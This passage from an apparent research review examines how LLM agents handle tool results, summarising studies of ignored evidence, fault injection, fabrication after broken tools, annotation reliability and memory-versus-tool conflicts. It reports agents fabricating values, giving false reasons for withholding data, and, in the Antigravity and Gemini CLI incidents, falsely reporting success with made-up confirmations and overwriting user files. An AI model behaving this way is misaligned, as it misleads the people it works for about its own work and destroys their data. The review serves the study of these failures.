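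These percentages are low partly because many of the debates had no tools. Those debates still count in the total, so 9.3% is not the rate at which agents ignored the results they received. A single debate could also have several labels. In 494 debates (15%), agents ignored a corrective signal, which could be a test result, a contradiction or a warning. In 1,993 (62%), they kept a wrong interpretation after a correction or a competing interpretation appeared. The measured rate of ignoring evidence therefore depends heavily on which of these labels one counts.

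Agreeing too early may be one reason why agents in the debates ignore tool results. After a group had agreed too early, its agents ignored a tool result in 11.6% of cases, 2.8 times as often as in debates at the same stage without early agreement. Pitre and colleagues caution that this pattern does not prove that the agreement caused the neglect.

Travel-planning agents often ignore information they have just looked up. In *PIVOT*, Zhang, Popa and colleagues (2026) gave single agents tools for finding trains, flights, hotels and restaurants, and asked them for complete itineraries. *PIVOT* describes ignored evidence as the dominant failure, at 44–47% of cases. For example, when a user asked for the highest-rated hotel in a chain, the agent retrieved one rated 4.9 but booked a lower-rated one.

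The 44–47% comes from *PIVOT*'s own diagnosis, in which a model works backwards from a list of requirements the plan failed to meet. A rule-based check found a value that contradicted a tool's output in only 27 of 112 failed runs (24%). In all 27, the agent had retrieved the correct value, and the wrong one first appeared in the final plan. The check is stricter than the diagnosis, since a plan that books the wrong hotel can still state that hotel's price and rating correctly. The models wrote no reasoning in 99.2% of the steps that produced a final plan, which may be why they failed to compare the plan with what they had found.

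Zhang and colleagues saw a different pattern on GAIA, a set of general research questions, where agents typically failed because they never retrieved the evidence they needed. Who&When draws partly on the same questions, yet Wang and colleagues found contradicting evidence in most of its failed runs. The two findings are compatible because showing that an answer is wrong often takes less evidence than finding the right one. In the gym search, the word "simulated" showed that the distances were unverified but did not supply the real ones.

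The main counts compare as follows.

| Source | Failed runs | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 95 | Error started with a misread or dropped observation | 11% |
| Wang and colleagues | 95 | Evidence against the error was available to an agent but unused | 63% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 1,184 | Decisive error was a misread output or an ignored signal | 8.5% |
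| Pitre and colleagues | 3,211 | Agents ignored a tool result or did not share it | 9.3% |
| Pitre and colleagues | 3,211 | Agents misread a tool result | 0.4% |
| *PIVOT* | 112 | Final plan contradicted a value that a tool had returned | 24% |

None of these runs used the leading models of late 2026, so the figures may be too high for current agents.

### What failed runs cannot show

All the shares in the table come from failed runs, so they do not give the chance that an agent will ignore contrary evidence when it receives some. Let E mean that a run contains evidence against the agent's error, and D that the agents leave it unused. Wang and colleagues estimated P(D | E, failure), which is 60/68, or 88%. The rate over all runs is

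P(D | E) = P(D | E, failure) × P(failure | E) + P(D | E, success) × P(success | E).

If half of all runs with such evidence succeeded, and the agents used the evidence in every successful run, the overall rate would be 44%, half the published figure. Wang and colleagues examined no successful runs, so we can't tell from their data whether this scenario is realistic.

Zhao and colleagues did include successful runs. Signs of an error appeared in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones. Agents responded to at least one sign while recovery was still possible in 92% of the successful runs but only 37% of the failed ones. The 92% must refer to runs in which a sign appeared, since only 74% of successful runs had one. If the 37% does too, agents responded in time in about 56% of all runs with a sign of error and did not in about 44%.

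This is the closest any of these studies comes to an overall rate, but comparing the two groups exaggerates the difference in how agents behave. A successful run never reaches a point of no return, so its agent has the entire run to respond. Half of the failed runs had become unrecoverable by about step 12, but the first visible sign of failure came at a median of about step 16, so in many failed runs the clearest sign probably appeared too late to count. Successful runs also include, by definition, those in which the agent corrected its errors. In 71% of the 610 successful runs, the agent recovered from at least one error.

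Pitre and colleagues compared 500 successful debates with failed ones and found errors with tools or evidence in 39% of the successes and 38% of the failures. A wrong interpretation persisted after a correction in 8% of the successes and 60% of the failures. This fits the idea that recovery matters more than the first mistake, but the study labelled the two groups differently. The model that labelled the successes was not told how they had ended, whereas the prompt for labelling the failures implied that something had gone wrong. Pitre and colleagues therefore interpret only the large differences, and even those may partly result from the difference in labelling.

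An experiment can avoid selecting for failure by introducing the contradiction deliberately. Gurram did this by altering each agent's first tool call after the model had written it, for instance by changing a request about London to one about Manchester. The agent had therefore asked for the right thing and could detect the change only from the result.

Of the 277 tasks that agents had answered correctly without the change and in which their calls ran without errors after it, 186 (67%) went from right to wrong. In all, 286 tasks went from right to wrong, and in 157 of them the agent never repeated the call with the correct argument. These figures do not depend on an annotator's view of what the agent should have noticed. However, they come from seven older models in a harness with known faults, and a plausible weather report gives an agent less reason for suspicion than an error message does.

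### The effect of hindsight

Contradicting evidence is easier to recognise for someone who knows that the run failed. Wang and colleagues' annotator read each run to the end before filling in the form, and Zhao and colleagues' annotators also identified the decisive error in retrospect. The agent had only the record up to its current step, in which the crucial line may have been one of hundreds. In 36 of Wang and colleagues' 68 runs, the contradicting evidence appeared only after the error had occurred.

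To measure the effect of hindsight, Zhao and colleagues showed a separate model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, only the beginning of a run and asked it to judge whether the run was already unrecoverable. They tested it on 2,659 such openings from 300 failed and 300 successful runs.

When the model judged that a run was lost, it was right 82% of the time. But it recognised only 18.2% of the lost runs when it knew just the task's name, and 28.8% when it also had the task's main requirements. It warned of fewer than 9% of failures before they became irreversible. Having the requirements helped most where the agent had ignored one of them, raising recognition from 3% to 22%.

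The test suggests that much of what looks obvious afterwards was hard to see at the time, at least for a model. Zhao and colleagues tested only one model as the observer, so a human expert following the run live might have done better. The result also does not excuse every neglected observation, because an agent can fail to foresee that a run is lost and still have no good reason to ignore the word "cancelled".

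### How far the labels can be trusted

Researchers usually check labels by having two annotators work independently and measuring how often they agree. Some agreement happens by chance, so many report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for it:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

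Agreement between annotators depends on what they have to decide. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, which tested agents with deliberately broken tools, two Claude models labelled the same 216 runs in two ways. When they assigned each run to a category of behaviour, such as drifting from the goal or fabricating, they agreed on 67%. They would have agreed on about a fifth of the runs by chance, so their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.58. When they compared each final answer with the known correct result and labelled it correct, fabricated or an honest failure, they agreed on 94%, with a kappa of 0.91.

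Wang and colleagues' evidence counts are of a less reliable kind because they depend on judging whether an agent "acknowledged" evidence or "never mentioned" it. Wang and colleagues don't report how well these judgments agree with those of human annotators. The annotator rated its own confidence as high for 38 of the 95 failed runs, medium for 55 and low for 2.

People checked at least some of the labels in the other two large counts. For *Failure as a Process*, Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, then two people reviewed each failed run and decided the final ones, with kappas between 0.78 and 0.94 for the main labels. Pitre and colleagues had three people annotate 200 of their failed debates and found that the automatic labels matched the agreed human labels well (an F1 score of 0.84 on the detailed categories, where 1 is perfect). But a random sample of 200 would, on average, include only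 about one of the debates with a misread tool result, so this check provides almost no evidence about the accuracy of that count.

People can also agree with each other and be wrong, as happened when Gurram tested ways of scoring agents. The benchmark's stored reference for each task described the task instead of giving its answer. For example, the reference for a weather question might be "Weather analysis for Mumbai". One scoring method accepted any answer that contained the start of the reference or one of a few words from it, so an answer that mentioned Mumbai would pass whatever temperature it gave. Another took a majority vote of three language models, which compared the answer with the same reference.

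Gurram replaced both with a program that uses no language model. Because the simulated tools always return the same result for the same request, the program can work out what a correct run should have received. It checks four things:

- whether the agent ran the required tools;
- whether the calls that actually ran had the right arguments;
- whether any change the agent was supposed to make, such as creating an event, took place;
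- whether the values in the final answer match what the correct tool calls return.

A run counts as correct only if it passes every check that applies. The three methods gave very different results on the same runs.

| Model | Runs | Correct, by Gurram's program | Correct, by string matching | Correct, by three model judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 35 | 77.1% | 54.3% | 48.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 306 | 69.3% | 71.2% | 34.0% |
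| GPT-4.1-mini | 306 | 66.3% | 74.2% | 43.1% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 306 | 56.5% | 60.8% | 20.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 306 | 47.1% | 68.3% | 30.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 306 | 32.7% | 52.6% | 28.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 306 | 5.6% | 63.4% | 29.4% |

Gemini 2.0 Flash almost never ran a tool in this harness, but its answers named the right city or event, so string matching passed most of them. The judges were too lenient with this model and too strict with the others.

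Three people also labelled 100 runs using the same references. They agreed closely with one another (0.88 on a version of kappa for more than two annotators), but their majority label differed from the program's on 18 of the 85 runs that it could score. Gurram compared those 18 with the correct tool results, which supported the program in 16 cases and the human majority in none, with two ambiguous. In eight of the 18, the agent had run no tool but described a plausible result. The annotators could not check such an answer against the correct values, so they could agree on a wrong label.

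The scoring method also changes an experiment's apparent result. Altering the first tool call raised the measured error rate by 22 percentage points under the program's scoring and by 2.5 points under the three judges' scoring, but lowered it by 3.2 points under string matching. The judges' agreement with the human majority also depended on the choice of judge and the wording of the prompt, with kappa ranging from 0.21 to 0.72 across 17 combinations. Gurram's approach requires tools whose correct output a program can reproduce, so it could not replace the annotators who read open-ended web searches in Who&When.

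Finding the step where an error started is harder for annotators than judging steps one by one. In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) had human experts label 8,509 steps from 1,000 runs as correct, neutral or incorrect. Misinterpreting a tool's output or fabricating evidence counted as incorrect. Two experts labelled each run independently and agreed on 89.1% of the steps, with a kappa of 0.77.

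Fan and colleagues then gave the same task to 20 language models. The best, a version of Gemini 3 Flash, matched the human label on 81.6% of steps but identified the first incorrect step in only 65.8% of runs. The second score also counts runs in which neither the model nor the experts found an error, so the model may have done worse on runs that contained one. The two models they examined in detail tended to label too many steps as correct. A model annotator with this tendency would miss some neglected observations, while hindsight would lead it to find too many. Nobody has measured which effect is larger in Wang and colleagues' counts.

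Wang and colleagues compared their annotator's choice of step with the human labels for the decisive mistake in Who&When. The annotator chose the same step in 40 of 88 runs and came within one step in 52. It chose an earlier step in 37 runs and a later one in 11. Earlier choices are to be expected because the annotation form calls for the first fault, while the human label marks the mistake whose correction would have saved the run. The comparison supports the finding that errors enter early, but it does not test whether agents really had contradicting evidence and left it unused, because the human labels do not cover that.

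## What do agents do with error messages and incomplete results?

Fault injection removes much of the guesswork of labelling old runs, because the experimenter deliberately breaks a chosen tool call and so knows which result is faulty and what the right answer would have been. In these experiments, agents usually respond to an explicit error message, though not always well. They make mistakes much more often when a faulty result looks correct.

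### Nine ways to break a tool

For *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford built a test environment called RetryRealistic. Its agents have eight tools: four for files, and one each for shell commands, database queries, web requests and arithmetic. The files, databases and web server are real, and the server runs on the same machine. When an agent lacks permission to read a file, the operating system itself refuses to open it. The agents work on 30 tasks, each of which needs a minimum of two to seven tool calls. Every task has a known answer and a planned way around the fault.

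Each task specifies which call will fail, and the fault occurs the first time the agent makes that call. After a timeout, a network error or a locked database, each retry has a 50% chance of working. The other six faults recur on every retry, so the agent has to work around the fault or report that the data is unavailable.

Four agents each completed 525 runs with a fault, 2,100 in all. A separate model, Claude Opus 5.5, compared each final answer with the known answer. A run counted as correct if the answer was right, even if the agent had used a workaround. It counted as fabricated if the agent asserted wrong or unsupported values, and as an honest failure if the agent gave no result or reported that the data was unavailable.

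| Agent | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 19.0% | 18.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 5.5% | 26.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0% | 18.7% | 48.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9% | 25.9% | 55.2% |
| All four | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% |

An agent can recover well and still fabricate often when it fails. Claude Haiku 4.5 found the right answer almost as often as DeepSeek-V4, but when it failed, it fabricated about half the time, compared with 17% for DeepSeek-V4 and around 30% for the two Llama models.

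These labels are so broad that a slip in arithmetic counts as a fabrication and a run that ends without an answer counts as an honest failure. Kaynar and colleagues also ran every task without a fault but do not report how those runs ended, so it is unclear how many of the fabrications the faults caused. This matters most for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024 that might have failed many of the tasks even without the faults.

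### Partial results do the most damage

The outcome also depended on the kind of fault.

| Fault | If the agent repeats the call | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial result | Damaged again | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed output | Same corruption | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Permission denied | Always fails | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Timeout | Works half the time | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
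| Network error | Works half the time | 58.3% | 13.9% | 27.8% |
| Login required | Always fails | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Program ends with an error code | Always fails | 55.6% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
| Not found | Always fails | 58.6% | 11.1% | 30.3% |
| Database locked | Works half the time | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

A partial result is a plausible fragment of the real result, returned without an error message. In all four agents, partial results led to more fabrication than any other fault. Even DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 27.2% of runs with partial results, and these runs account for about three quarters of its fabrications.

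Kaynar and colleagues conclude that agents fabricate when they receive partial or misleading data but honestly report failure when they are flatly denied. The table supports this for partial results, but malformed output led to fabrication only slightly more often than denied permission did. The main difference is between partial results and the other eight faults.

They also conclude that the type of fault matters more than the choice of model. Fault type explains 6.1% of the variation in whether a run ended in fabrication, and model choice explains 3.8%. Both figures are small, and the second would change with a different selection of models.

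The 38.3% fabrication rate probably understates the effect of a partial result, because it includes runs in which the agent received intact data. In some of these runs the agent never made the targeted call, and in 84 others the fault had nothing to alter, for instance because the query returned a single row. The fault changed what the agent saw in 223 of the 324 runs. If all the fabrications occurred in those 223 runs, the rate among them would be 56%.

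Some of the counted fabrications, however, may be accurate reports of what the tool returned. When the fault affects a web request, it rescales the numbers in the response instead of removing rows. An agent that repeats such a number accurately still counts as fabricating, although it had no sign that anything was wrong.

The rate of honest failure after denied permission was probably high because many agents had no way to succeed. The operating system blocked the file whichever tool the agent used, and the agents were not allowed to change the file's permissions. When Kaynar and colleagues lifted that ban, DeepSeek-V4's share of correct answers on these tasks rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, though Llama-3.1-8B's rose only from 0% to 4.2%.

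### Silent ingestion

In one run, the agent had to add up revenue from a table. A truncated read returned half the rows, and the agent answered "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00". The correct total was $48,750.

Kaynar and colleagues use the term "silent ingestion" for when an agent immediately accepts a faulty tool result as valid, without retrying or flagging a problem, and bases its answer on it. For example, an agent might receive only part of a table, do the correct calculation on that part, and report the result as if it covered the whole table.

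The agent used every row it received, so it did not ignore the observation in the usual sense. Its mistake was to write "across all rows", which claims more than the result supports. Of the four departures, this is closest to a misread observation, because the agent took a part for the whole. However, the result did not indicate that it was incomplete, although a careful agent could have checked the number of rows against a separate count. The answer also agrees with everything the tool returned, so a program that compares the two is unlikely to catch the error.

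The best evidence for this explanation is an experiment that varied only what the faulty call returned. On 27 of the tasks, the same call failed in the same place, and the agent received a misleading partial result, a valid but empty result, or a message that the data was unavailable.

| What the call returned | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial result | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
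| Empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| Denial | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

Because the experimenters chose what each agent received, the 19-point difference between the first and last rows is good evidence that the content of the result causes fabrication. The share of honest failures hardly changed. Denials led to fewer fabrications than partial results did, and correct answers rose by about the same amount. This is probably because agents that know the data is missing look for it elsewhere, and here, unlike with the locked files, they could often find it.

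How much an explicit denial helped depended on the model. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 25% of runs with partial results and in none with denials. Llama-3.1-8B, the smaller model, fabricated in 37% and 33%, so telling it that the data was missing made little difference. Two other results fit the same explanation. An instruction never to fabricate reduced fabrication after explicit errors but not after partial results, and removing the agents' written reasoning increased fabrication after every fault.

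### Does retrying protect an agent?

Kaynar and colleagues also counted how often agents repeated a failing call when the fault was persistent.

| Repeats of the failing call | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 45.1% | 20.7% | 34.3% | 1,322 |
| 2 | 19.0% | 11.9% | 69.0% | 84 |
| 3 or more | 10.9% | 7.0% | 82.2% | 129 |

They use these figures to argue against another explanation of fabrication, in which an agent keeps retrying, runs short of steps and then makes something up. The figures do count against that explanation, since fabrication was rarest among the agents that retried most, but this doesn't establish that retrying prevents fabrication.

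The table counts only repeats of calls that visibly failed. Partial and malformed results are returned as successes, so runs with those faults fall into the first row whatever the agent did, and they raise that row's fabrication rate. Based on the published percentages, the rate would be about 14% without them. When the fault was a denied permission or a required login, the fabrication rate stayed between 11% and 15% however often the agent retried.

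The agents also chose whether to retry, so the rows may differ in model, task and fault as well as in persistence. An agent that repeats a call that cannot succeed until its 20 steps run out gives no answer, which counts as an honest failure even if the agent never recognised the problem. An experimenter would have to assign retrying at random to find out whether it helps.

When a tool returned faulty data as if the call had succeeded, the researchers counted how often agents repeated the call. Agents repeated it at most once in 554 of 609 runs (91%), and 27.8% of those 554 runs ended in fabrication. The other 55 runs are too few to show whether repeating the call helps, and it may not, since the same call would return damaged data again. An agent that became suspicious and switched to a different tool would also count as not repeating the call, so agents may not have accepted the data in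 all 554 runs.

### When the tool reports its own failure

In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) independently tested how much it matters whether a tool labels its failure as a failure. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for facts from invented company systems, such as an account balance or a product's stock level. The model had to call a tool, which always returned something unusable, even on a retry. The model had no other source, so the only honest response was to report the failure.

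An answer counted as dishonest if it stated a value without a warning or gave a false reason for not stating a value, such as a nonexistent privacy policy. Almost all the dishonest answers stated a value without a warning. The figures below come from a prompt that told the model to base its answer on the returned value, with 86 questions for each type of failure.

| What the tool returned | Status in the response | Dishonest answers |
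|---|---|---|
| A placeholder such as "[REDACTED]" | ok | 45.3% |
| Unreadable text in place of the value | ok | 23.3% |
| Outdated data or an unavailable value | ok | 18.6% |
| A response without the needed field | ok | 14.0% |
| No data | ok | 8.1% |
| A response cut off before the value | ok | 3.5% |
| A server error | error | 0.0% |
| A timeout | error | 0.0% |

The model never gave a dishonest answer when the status was "error". With a neutral prompt that didn't mention tool results, the rate of dishonest answers after an error was still only 1.2%.

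The highest figure in the table counts an agent as fabricating whether it made up a number or repeated the placeholder and gave the balance as "[REDACTED]". The second answer would hardly mislead a customer, but Sethi and colleagues do not give separate figures for the two.

Truncation was the most harmful fault for Kaynar and colleagues, but in this experiment it produced only three dishonest answers in 86. These results are compatible because the agent in the revenue example could still calculate a total from the remaining rows, whereas here the cut removed the one value the user had asked for, and the gap was obvious. Truncation is therefore most dangerous when the agent can still produce the expected kind of answer from what remains.

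The two experiments had different results for explicit errors. Kaynar and colleagues' agents still fabricated in 13% to 15% of runs after a denied permission or a required login, possibly because their tasks involved several tools and steps, so an agent missing one item could construct an answer from other data. Sethi and colleagues' model had one tool and one question. The models also differed, so the comparison cannot establish why the results differed.

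### Two responses to a visible error

A visible error message can determine an agent's next action. In *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) continued a coding agent's run from a point where a command had already failed with a ValueError, Python's error for a value that a program can't handle. In nine continuations the message stayed in the agent's input, and the agent went straight to editing the code every time. The researchers hid the message in nine others, and each time the agent ran another command and got the same error. The agent was clearly using the message, but the experiment covered only one model and one kind of error, and the message pointed to something the agent could fix.

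The same error message can also lead one agent to fix the problem and another to carry on without fixing it. *Lightweight Tool Probing* (Mao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compares two agents that had to start a simulated car. Both ran on the same model but received different background information about their tools. In both runs, the command to start the engine returned an error because the doors were unlocked. One agent locked the doors, pressed the brake fully and started the engine. The other continued with the rest of the task with the engine off.

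The second agent either neglected or overrode the error, but its actions alone do not show which. Mao and colleagues chose this example after seeing how the runs had ended, so we can't infer from it how often agents behave this way. In another of their car tasks, an agent running on Qwen3-8B gave up on the engine after an error about the brake, then set the navigation to the wrong destination. The error changed what this agent did, but the agent abandoned part of the task instead of fixing the problem.

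### When an empty result means the wrong question

An empty result is harder to interpret than an error, because it can be a true answer. If a search for defects returns no rows, there may have been no defects, or the search may have looked in the wrong place.

*The Semantic Training Gap* (Chethan, 2026) describes an agent that misread an empty search result while analysing data from a simulated factory. A user asked about quality problems at the bonding station. The agent searched the database for a station called "BOND-1", but the station's identifier was "S4". The search returned zero rows. The agent took this to mean "no failures recorded" and reported that the station's quality was excellent. In fact, the bonding station had the highest rate of quality reports on the line that week.

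In this run, the agent first made up an identifier, which was an error in its action rather than a departure from a tool result. It then misread the empty result, which showed only that the database held no records under that name. Made-up identifiers were common in this system. In a test of 72 tool calls where the agent could enter any text as an identifier, it made up 43% of the identifiers. Chethan did not measure how often the agent then misread the empty results.

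The experiments with empty results suggest that most agents avoid this error most of the time. Kaynar and colleagues' agents fabricated in 19.8% of runs after an empty result, and Sethi and colleagues' model answered dishonestly in 8.1% of cases. But those tasks required a value that the agent could not supply without data, whereas in the factory an empty result looked like a complete and welcome answer.

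### A correct answer to a different question

A tool can also return a complete, accurate result about the wrong thing. Gurram caused this by altering one argument of each agent's first call. The alteration swapped one city for another, replaced a patient's identifier with another patient's, shifted a date by 180 days, or substituted a related drug.

Gurram compared 1,085 pairs of runs, in which the same model did the same task with and without the change. The error rate rose from 52.4% to 74.5%, an increase of 22.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval: 18.4 to 25.5). The rate was already high without the change, partly because the harness did not tell the models which parameters the tools needed, so many calls failed regardless of the change.

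In the 376 pairs where the run with the change made at least one call and no call was rejected as invalid, errors rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. This gives a better idea of what happens when a wrong result reaches the agent, but the comparison is less rigorous because Gurram selected these pairs by what happened after the change.

Five of the seven models had error rates 25 to 36 points higher with the change. The other two, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, showed almost no increase because they often ran no tools, not because they were more careful. Gemini 2.0 Flash ran none in 165 of its 175 runs, and GPT-4o-mini ran none in 95 of 175 and often wrote calls that the tools rejected.

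In 157 cases, a right answer became wrong and the agent never made the call with the correct argument. The agent's own argument had been right in 152 of these cases. In 135 of the 157, the answer also contained values that the correct result did not support. Users often could not see the swap either. When the altered call ran without errors, only 22.1% of the final answers contained the substituted value, such as the other city's name.

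Gurram concludes that agents rarely notice the wrong result and repeat the call correctly, but the figures allow for somewhat more recovery than that. Of the 277 previously solved tasks in which the altered run's calls all went through, 91 were still solved. Gurram's program also checks the arguments, so in most of those 91 the agent must eventually have made the correct call. This means agents recovered in up to a third of cases. Some of the 39 agents that ended up refusing the task may also have noticed that something was wrong.

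### Lost files

The best-known real-world case of an agent ignoring a failure dates from July 2025. Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, and asked it to move the files from some coding experiments into a new folder. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, the command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if the folder existed. Its move commands then overwrote every file except one. Moving a file to a folder that doesn't exist may instead rename the file to the folder's name, so each file moved replaces the one before it.

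According to Slashdot, Gupta looked for the new folder on the desktop and couldn't find it. After several failed searches, the agent wrote that the files were gone. Gupta published an account, *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*, under the username anuraag2601 and attached a log of the session to a public bug report.

If the failed command returned an error message, the agent ignored or misread it. If it returned none, the agent's mistake was to assume the command had worked and move the files without first checking that the folder existed. A press report collected by the AI Incident Database describes the agent as failing to recognise that the command had not worked, which fits either possibility. The agent wrote that the command "likely failed silently", but this is weak evidence because "likely" marks it as a guess, and the agent wrote it when the user was already asking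 where the files had gone.

A user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, described a similar loss in *Agent bulk rename destroyed 883 files (bash regex in zsh)*. The agent wrote a renaming script for one command shell, but the script ran in another, and files overwrote each other. According to the user, the agent did not check for duplicate names or count the files before or after the renaming. Counting them afterwards would have revealed the loss at once, though it would not have saved the files.

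In a third case, the agent assumed success and also invented evidence for it. *Antigravity bug* (2026), a user's report about Google's Antigravity coding tool, describes edits that the user accepted but the program never wrote to disk. The agent, running on Gemini 3 Flash, still reported success and supplied test results and made-up confirmations that the files existed. The program caused the initial fault, but a real check of the disk would have exposed it.

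## Why does a prior belief survive what the tool returned?

The agents that lost files kept acting as if an earlier command had worked. A belief like this can come from training or form during the run. For example, an agent that writes "I will create the folder and move the files into it" has described the folder before any tool has confirmed that it exists. Researchers have mostly studied these two sources separately, with different methods.

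### Knowledge from training

In *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2025) tested how often a model's own knowledge disagrees with its tools. Seven models answered questions from five benchmarks covering mathematics, science, the humanities and other subjects. Each model answered every question once from memory alone and once with tools alone, and the researchers discarded answers that broke these rules. They counted a "tool-memory conflict" whenever the two answers differed, then gave the model both answers and asked it to resolve the conflict.

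| Model | Answers differed | Only the tool-based answer was right | Only the memory answer was right | Chose memory when the tool-based answer was right | Chose the tool-based answer when memory was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.1% | 7.2% | 2.7% | 41.9% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.3% | 6.2% | 3.3% | 41.3% | 39.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5% | 9.1% | 3.0% | 40.2% | 44.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 26.9% | 8.3% | 11.6% | 37.3% | 35.8% |
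| Watt 8B | 48.6% | 4.8% | 18.9% | 51.4% | 0.0% |
| QwQ 32B | 75.4% | 5.6% | 33.4% | 24.5% | 0.1% |
| Groq-Llama-3 8B | 83.2% | 1.2% | 38.1% | 16.4% | 0.2% |

The first three columns are shares of all questions, and the last two are shares of the conflicts in which the named source was right. In these conflicts, the four models at the top of the table chose the wrong answer about 40% of the time, whether it came from memory or from a tool. They had no strong preference for either source and did only slightly better than chance. GPT-4o chose its memory over a correct tool-based answer on about 3% of all questions (41.9% of 7.2%), and the other three models had similar figures.

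The conflict rate alone does not show that models favor their memory over tool results. Groq-Llama-3 had the highest rate, but its tool-based answer was right and its memory-based answer wrong on only 1.2% of questions. Calculators and search engines are rarely that unreliable, so the model probably called its tools incorrectly or misread the results, which would make relying on its memory reasonable.

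There are also reasons to be cautious about the last two columns. Cheng and colleagues define the measure as the chance of choosing memory when the tool-based answer is right, but later describe it as a general tendency to rely on memory. Watt's 51.4% exactly equals the share of questions on which its two answers agreed, which suggests a mistake. The paper also gives the average conflict rate as 49.8%, but the seven rates in the table average 39.9%.

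Conflicts were most common in mathematics and other technical subjects, and least common in the humanities and social sciences. The rate often exceeded 70–80% on arithmetic and algorithmic tasks, compared with 30–40% on common-sense reasoning. This is consistent with models estimating sums that a calculator computes exactly. These rates show where a model's memory is unreliable, but not where the model is most likely to keep its answer when a tool contradicts it.

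Cheng and colleagues also tried three remedies. A warning about possible misinformation lowered the conflict rate by 0.3 to 4.3 percentage points. Presenting the material as someone's opinion lowered the rate for some models but slightly raised it for GPT-4o and Llama. Retrieving extra documents lowered it most, by 1.9 to 19.7 points. These figures again measure how often the two answers differ, so a remedy could lower the rate without making the model better at choosing the right answer.

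### When the tool is known to be right

Measuring how often memory overrides a correct tool result requires controlling what the tool returns. *MemToC* (Varlamov, Zinnatullin et al., 2026) did this with 542 factual questions. Each model first gave its best guess without tools, then saw the same question with a tool call already made and a result that the researchers had chosen to be right or wrong. For every answer, they therefore knew whether the model's memory and the tool's result were each correct.

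Four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters followed the tool in 86.0% to 93.1% of cases where the tool was right and their remembered answer was wrong. They therefore kept the remembered answer in at most 14% of these cases, and probably fewer, because the rest also include refusals and other answers. In a single test, the larger Llama 3.3 70B followed the tool in 96% of cases. When the tool was wrong and the remembered answer was right, the small models kept their answer in only 6.5% to 17.1% of cases, so they usually followed the tool whether it was right or wrong.

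This is far from the 40% in the earlier study, but the two studies used different models and different tasks. Cheng and colleagues showed the model two answers side by side and asked it to choose, often on a mathematics problem that it could try to work out again. In *MemToC* the model received one result, in the usual tool format, on a question of fact. The *MemToC* set-up is closer to an agent's loop, and in it small models seldom override a correct result with what they learned in training.

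Even a prompt sentence that has nothing to do with reliability can affect whether a model follows its tool. The prompt in *MemToC* told the model that it could not call the tool again. When Varlamov and colleagues removed that sentence for Llama-3.1-8B, the model followed correct tools 9.3 points less often.

### Conflicts between memory and text in the prompt

Researchers have done much more work on a simpler case, in which the prompt contains a passage that contradicts what the model learned in training. They call this context-memory conflict. Some studies found that models stick to their memory, and others found that they follow the passage. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) argues that the result depends on how much knowledge the task requires.

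They tested six models, including GPT-5.2, and first established what each believed by checking that it gave the same answer to several versions of a question. They then wrote passages that agreed with the belief, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. One absurd passage attributed the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to a dance party. They used the same passages in tasks with different instructions.

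Contradicting a model's prior belief made little difference when the task was to copy a sentence from the passage, but every model did worse when the task was to answer only from the passage. The drop was largest for GPT-5.2, at about 31 points for the absurd passages, so a stronger model was not better at answering from the passage instead of its prior belief.

The opposite instruction also failed. When Sun, Bai and Dredze told the models to ignore the passage and answer from memory, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% with an agreeing passage, 71.8% with an absurd contradiction and only 33.7% with a plausible one. Models therefore seem to mix the two sources even when told to use only one, and this can cause errors whichever source they were told to use. For agents, this matters most in tasks such as diagnosing a fault, which require both general knowledge and the latest tool output.

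The same problem can affect a model that grades other models. Sun, Bai and Dredze had GPT-4o judge whether answers matched a reference, and compared its verdicts with human annotators' on 50 examples. The humans agreed with one another more (kappa 0.90) than GPT-4o agreed with them (0.79). In one case, GPT-4o rejected an answer that matched the reference because the answer also repeated dangerous dental advice from the passage. A model that labels agents' runs could mark a faithful reading of a strange tool result as an error.

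### How wording can decide the outcome

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested 31 open-weight models on prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". Larger models tended to give the memorised answer more often, though this varied between model families. The wording of the question had a much larger effect. Qwen3-14B gave the memorised answer in 0.0% of cases with the question above, and in 95.0% when the prompt instead ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is".

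Neither number is a fixed property of the model, so a single rate for how often a model answers from memory instead of its input means little without the exact prompt. An agent's own thoughts are part of its prompt. A thought that begins "Of course, the order is" could bring back an old belief in the same way, although nobody has tested this in an agent.

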